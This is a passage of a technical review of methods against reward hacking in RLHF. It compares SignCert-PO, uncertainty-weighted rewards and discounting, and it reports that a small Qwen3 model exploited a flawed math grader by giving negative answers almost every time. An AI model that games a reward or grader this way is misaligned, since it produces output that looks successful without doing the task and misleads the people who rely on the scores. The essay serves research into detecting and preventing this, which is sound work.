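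The weight is negative when $\Delta$ is less than $\epsilon$. Suppose a response's features are at distance 2 from the average and $\epsilon$ is 0.25, so the penalty is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. An advantage of 2 becomes 1.5, and one of 0.6 becomes 0.1. An advantage of 0.1 becomes −0.4, so training makes the response less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. An advantage of −0.1 becomes +0.4. A small change in a score near the average can therefore reverse a sizeable update.

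Negative weights are common, because Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ so that a chosen fraction of the responses in every batch gets one. In their main experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, the best fraction was 40%. They reason that for each of these responses, some plausible reward model would put it on the other side of the average. But other plausible reward models would give the original sign, so this argument supports ignoring the response more than reversing its update. In an appendix, they also consider averaging over plausible last-layer weights instead of assuming the worst. If the trained weights are at the centre of the distribution, the average advantage is the original one, and the weighting has no effect. As with reward penalties, the case for weighting rests on caution about errors that optimisation will exploit.

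### Tests with a gold model

Ono and colleagues applied the weights to Dr.GRPO, a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates advantages within a group of sampled responses. They sampled eight responses per prompt. For TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, they trained the proxy on about 116,000 pairs; for AlpacaFarm, they trained it on responses to 10,000 general instructions. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer.

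| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| UWO | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
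| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

UWO and AdvPO are the uncertainty penalties described earlier. BSPO, or behaviour-supported policy optimisation, discourages the policy from producing responses unlike those in the existing data.

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six columns, but its lead was large only with Pythia 1B and with the smaller Qwen model on AlpacaFarm. There, Dr.GRPO made the policy worse, while SignCert-PO improved it by about 11 points. With the two larger models on TL;DR, SignCert-PO's lead over Dr.GRPO was within the variation between seeds. With the smaller Qwen model on TL;DR, weighting did not improve on Dr.GRPO, and BSPO won by 12 points.

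The results for UWO contradict the earlier success of Coste and colleagues with the same kind of penalty. With Pythia 1B, UWO fell below the starting model, even when Ono and colleagues replaced its three small reward models with three full-sized ones (5.9%). One UWO summary mostly repeated the word "help". Errors shared by the reward models would explain such an output, because a disagreement penalty cannot detect them. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code, so the results for those two methods depend on how faithfully they reproduced them.

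For Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO beat Dr.GRPO under both judges, though the win rates varied greatly between them. When judged by Gemma 3, a Google model not used in training, SignCert-PO's summaries beat the references 43.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for AdvPO and 13.3% for Dr.GRPO. With GPT-4.1 Nano as judge, the win rates were 78.5% for SignCert-PO and 28.6% for Dr.GRPO. SignCert-PO also kept a lead of at least 28 points when Ono and colleagues sampled 4 or 16 responses per prompt instead of 8. It added almost nothing to the time per training step.

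### Which responses lose weight

Ono and colleagues motivate SignCert-PO with a toy problem that has eight possible responses. Two of them have the highest proxy rewards but low true rewards, and their features are far from the average. Distant features make $\Delta$ small, so SignCert-PO suppresses these two responses, and the true reward keeps rising.

Weighting worked differently in the language experiments, where it mainly affected responses with near-average scores rather than unusual responses with suspiciously high ones. When Ono and colleagues sorted the policy's responses by weight, the size of the advantage varied strongly between the groups, but the distance from the average features hardly varied.

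In a further run, Ono and colleagues dropped the distance from the measure and based the weight on the size of the advantage alone, which amounts to subtracting the same constant from the size of every advantage in the batch. The win rate with Pythia 1B was 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for Dr.GRPO. About 33 of the 39 points gained therefore required no information about how unusual a response was. The experiment is good evidence that weakening or reversing updates from near-average responses helps, but only modest evidence that detecting unfamiliar responses does.

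### Proxy and gold reward during training

For Pythia 1B, the gold reward under Dr.GRPO peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then collapsed, while the proxy reward kept rising. SignCert-PO, which applies the weights, reached a higher gold reward at a fraction of that divergence and avoided the collapse.

Ono and colleagues also measured how often the proxy and gold models agreed on which of two responses from the current policy was better. Under Dr.GRPO, agreement fell towards 50%, the level of chance. Under SignCert-PO it stayed near 60%, which means the proxy still ranked about two pairs in five wrongly. Agreement was higher under SignCert-PO at every KL divergence they compared, so the weights affected where the policy moved as well as how far.

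Early stopping explains much of the difference in final win rates. The next table compares each method's final result on TL;DR with its best result during training.

| Method, Pythia 1B | End of training | Best point during training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.2% | 52.3% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 55.8% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 62.1% |

Weighting leads Dr.GRPO by 39 points at the end of training, but by only about 6 when each run is measured at its peak. Weighting helped mostly by preventing the decline after the peak. The remaining 6 points still matter, because even stopping the unweighted run at its peak would not have recovered them.

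Preventing the decline would be valuable to a developer who has no gold model and cannot see when true quality peaks. But that developer must also choose the fraction of negative weights, which Ono and colleagues chose by gold win rate. With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO won 20.3% at a fraction of 0.1, no better than Dr.GRPO, and 60.0% at 0.4. With the smaller Qwen model, its win rate fell from 66.0% at 0.1 to 60.1% at 0.4. Using the best Pythia setting for Qwen would have left SignCert-PO about 7 points below Dr.GRPO. Tuning the weights requires some fresh measure of quality, which a developer could also use to decide when to stop training.

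Agreement between the proxy and gold models would be a poor guide to the right fraction, even if a developer could measure it. With the smaller Qwen model, average agreement during training rose from 67% to 72% as the fraction grew from 0.1 to 0.5, while the win rate fell from 66.0% to 53.6%. A policy can keep to responses that the proxy ranks fairly accurately and still miss better ones.

Ono and colleagues also generated up to 20 times as many preference pairs for training the proxy. In single runs with Pythia 1B, the best SignCert-PO setting had a win rate of 78% with ten times the data, compared with 55% for Dr.GRPO. With 20 times the data, Dr.GRPO won 64%, while SignCert-PO won between 43% and 56% depending on the setting. They attribute the general decline at the largest data sizes to overfitting of the proxy. They also state that weighting does no harm when the reward model is already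 reliable. This fits the Qwen results better than the Pythia results, since both methods won about 95% with Qwen once the proxy had at least five times the data.

Improving the reward model during training helped nearly as much as weighting. Off-policy corrected reward modelling retrains the proxy as the policy changes, to keep it accurate on the policy's current outputs. In a single run, it raised Dr.GRPO's win rate with Pythia 1B from 21.0% to 57.6%. Combining it with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%, only slightly more than SignCert-PO alone, so the two methods probably correct many of the same errors.

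### Weighting together with a KL penalty

SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With Pythia 1B and a very weak penalty of $\beta = 0.001$, the gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate and gold reward than Dr.GRPO at the same $\beta$. At 0.01, its final gold reward was −8.42, compared with −12.7 for Dr.GRPO.

If every advantage has the same positive weight $w$ and the developer applies the KL penalty separately, training maximises $w$ times the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The best policy is then the same as with no weights and a penalty coefficient of $\beta/w$. For example, a weight of 0.4 at $\beta = 0.01$ is equivalent to no weights at $\beta = 0.025$. Without a KL penalty, the weight changes only the speed of training. A uniform weight in reinforcement learning can therefore have a lasting effect that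 it lacks in DPO, but only because it weakens the reward relative to the penalty.

SignCert-PO's weights are not uniform, so a stronger KL penalty would not reproduce them exactly. When Ono and colleagues increased the KL coefficient $\beta$ for Dr.GRPO, the policy stayed closer to its starting point, but its gold reward peaked lower than SignCert-PO's. They conclude that the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, while the weights influence its direction. However, they tested no $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.01$, Dr.GRPO reached a win rate of 55.8% before collapsing, so an intermediate penalty might have stopped it near that level.

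### Signal and noise in a group of rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (June 2026) weights each response by how much of the variation in rewards appears to be real. Its reward model predicts an interval for each reward, and the method converts the interval's width into a noise variance $N_i$ for response $i$. It estimates the signal variance $S$ by subtracting the average noise variance from the observed variance of the group's rewards. If $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, the weight and the weighted advantage are

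$$w_i = \frac{S}{S + N_i}, \qquad w_i\,\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sqrt{S}}$$

The weight is close to 1 for a precise reward and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

To illustrate the problem, the paper uses four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good, short answer scores 8, while a wordy one full of buzzwords scores 20 by mistake. The average of the four scores is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66.

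The formula reduces the bad answer's advantage but does not make the good answer's advantage positive. Suppose the bad answer's reward has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have noise variances of 1. The observed variance is about 44 and the average noise variance is about 26, which leaves a signal variance of about 18. The bad answer's weight is 0.15, and its advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.4. But the good answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the average still includes the mistaken score of 20 at full weight. Without that score, the average would be 5.3 and the good answer would be above it. Ono and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in SignCert-PO, where one large error can shift the average and reverse the signs of other advantages.

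The unweighted average also affects where training settles. Suppose a policy can write only two responses, the reference model writes each half the time, the proxy overrates one by 1 point, and $\beta$ is 0.2. If the advantage is the reward minus the policy's average reward, training settles on a policy that writes the overrated response 99.3% of the time. If both responses have a weight of 0.2, that falls to 73%. If only the overrated response has a weight of 0.2, it is still 99.3%. Once the overrated response is common, the average is close to its reward, so its advantage is close to zero. Training then favours it mainly by discouraging the other response, which still has full weight. Down-weighting suspicious responses therefore works better if the developer also leaves them out of the average.

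The conversion from interval width to noise also appears too harsh. For the paper's 90% intervals, it divides the full width by 1.645, but a normal distribution's 90% interval is twice 1.645 standard deviations wide. This makes the noise variance four times too large.

The published experiments measure how accurately the reward model predicts recorded scores for the half of the responses it is most certain about, but they do not test the weights. On UltraFeedback, the mean squared error was 0.383 for that half, compared with 1.481 for a random half and 0.403 for the best rival method. This shows that the intervals identify reliable predictions on familiar data. The experiments did not involve training a policy, so they do not test the abstract's claim that the method reduces reward hacking. The paper leaves wider tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

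### Discounting in grid worlds and simulated robots

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (April 2026) does train policies, though not language models. If $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among its five value estimates and $\sigma_h$ the disagreement among three simulated annotators, the method at its standard settings multiplies an action's estimated value by

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}$$

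In the grid worlds, an agent receives a proxy reward of 10 for reaching a goal and 4 for entering a trap that is harmful under the hidden true reward. Each step subtracts 0.1. The paper measured annotator disagreement of about 1.25 near the trap. That much disagreement reduces a value of 4 to 1.8, even if the value estimates agree with each other.

The discount cut visits to the traps from about 16 per episode to almost none in the smallest grid, and from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes in the largest. A test that removed components supports using both kinds of uncertainty. Visits fell only to 13.5 when the agent measured uncertainty without discounting, to 9 with annotator disagreement alone, and to 4 with disagreement among the value estimates alone.

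However, the simulation makes the traps easy to recognise. One annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the uncertainty signal marks the states the agent should avoid. In reward hacking, the difficult case is a bad response that every annotator rates highly.

It is also unclear whether the agent learned the intended task. Its true return in the smallest grid was −4.0, exactly the penalty for wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Its observed return was 9.1, which an agent would receive for walking straight to the goal. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the true reward omits the goal. Another table lists 141 trap visits in the largest grid without discounting and 10 with it, instead of 4,290 and 274, although it also covers the last 100 episodes.

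The robot tests used two simulated walkers in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For one of them, the paper treats a return of about 110 as normal walking, based on a separate policy trained to avoid jerky movements. Standard algorithms reached about 350, which the paper attributes to exploiting the simulator, while the discounted agent stayed near 110. But a method that learned more slowly could also have stayed near 110, so the return alone doesn't show whether the discounted agent's policy was safer or just weaker.

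### How normalisation can cancel a weight

A sound weight can still have no effect if the developer applies it at the wrong point in the calculation. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, whereas Dr.GRPO leaves out this division. Suppose that $k$ of $n$ responses have a reward of $w$ and the rest have 0. The average is $kw/n$ and the standard deviation is $w\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n$, so the advantages are

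$$\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}} \;\;\text{for the rewarded responses}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}} \;\;\text{for the rest}$$

The reward $w$ cancels, so if two of eight responses are rewarded, their advantage is 1.73 whether $w$ is 1 or 0.01. Under Dr.GRPO, the advantage is $0.75w$, which falls from 0.75 to 0.0075.

Lowering doubtful rewards before this normalisation may therefore have no effect. If one response in a group has a doubtful reward of 1 and the others have 0, multiplying the doubtful reward by 0.1 leaves its advantage unchanged. Multiplying the advantage after normalisation does reduce the update. The formula from June 2026 applies its weight after normalisation, and SignCert-PO avoids the problem by using Dr.GRPO.

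Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, showed that the cancellation can matter in practice. They studied training that adds several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Developers often give the less important reward a small weight. Suppose a correct answer earns 0.9 and a short one earns 0.1. If one of eight responses is correct but long, and two are short but wrong, the short ones have an advantage of −0.13. If no response is correct, the two short ones have an advantage of 1.73, the same as if brevity were the only reward. Small weights are therefore least effective on hard problems, where correct answers are rare.

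### Exploits of automatic graders

Li and colleagues tested this with a deliberately flawed grader for mathematics problems, which gave extra reward for any negative answer. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and solved 4.0% of the problems, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone. With the same weights, a 4-billion-parameter model resisted the exploit and solved 61.6%, compared with 63.4% for correctness alone. For the smaller model, every weight they tried for negative answers between 0.1 and 0.5 eventually led to almost entirely negative answers.

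Dr.GRPO, which removes the normalisation, also learned to give negative answers nearly every time when the two rewards had equal weights. In a simplified model where an attempt at a correct answer succeeds 30% of the time, Li and colleagues calculated that Dr.GRPO favours correctness if the flawed reward's weight is less than 0.3 times the correctness weight. Standard GRPO, starting from a policy that already favoured the exploit, kept to the exploit at every ratio they tried, down to 0.001.

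Li and colleagues' remedy gives no credit for the additional reward unless the answer is correct. With it, the two models solved 49.4% and 63.2% of the problems and gave negative answers about as rarely as after training on correctness alone. The rule requires one trustworthy reward to use as the condition. To choose it, they train briefly on each reward separately and take the one that moves the policy least. This method rightly selected correctness in all their tests.

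These experiments assign one weight to each type of reward, not a confidence weight to each response. Confidence weights would probably have little effect here, because a grader that always rewards negative answers would show no disagreement under repeated grading, and a fixed rule has no last layer from which to calculate $\Delta$. None of the four papers tests confidence weights for individual responses against an exploit of this kind. The papers also do not report that any frontier laboratory uses such weights to train its models, so they do not show whether the method works at that scale.
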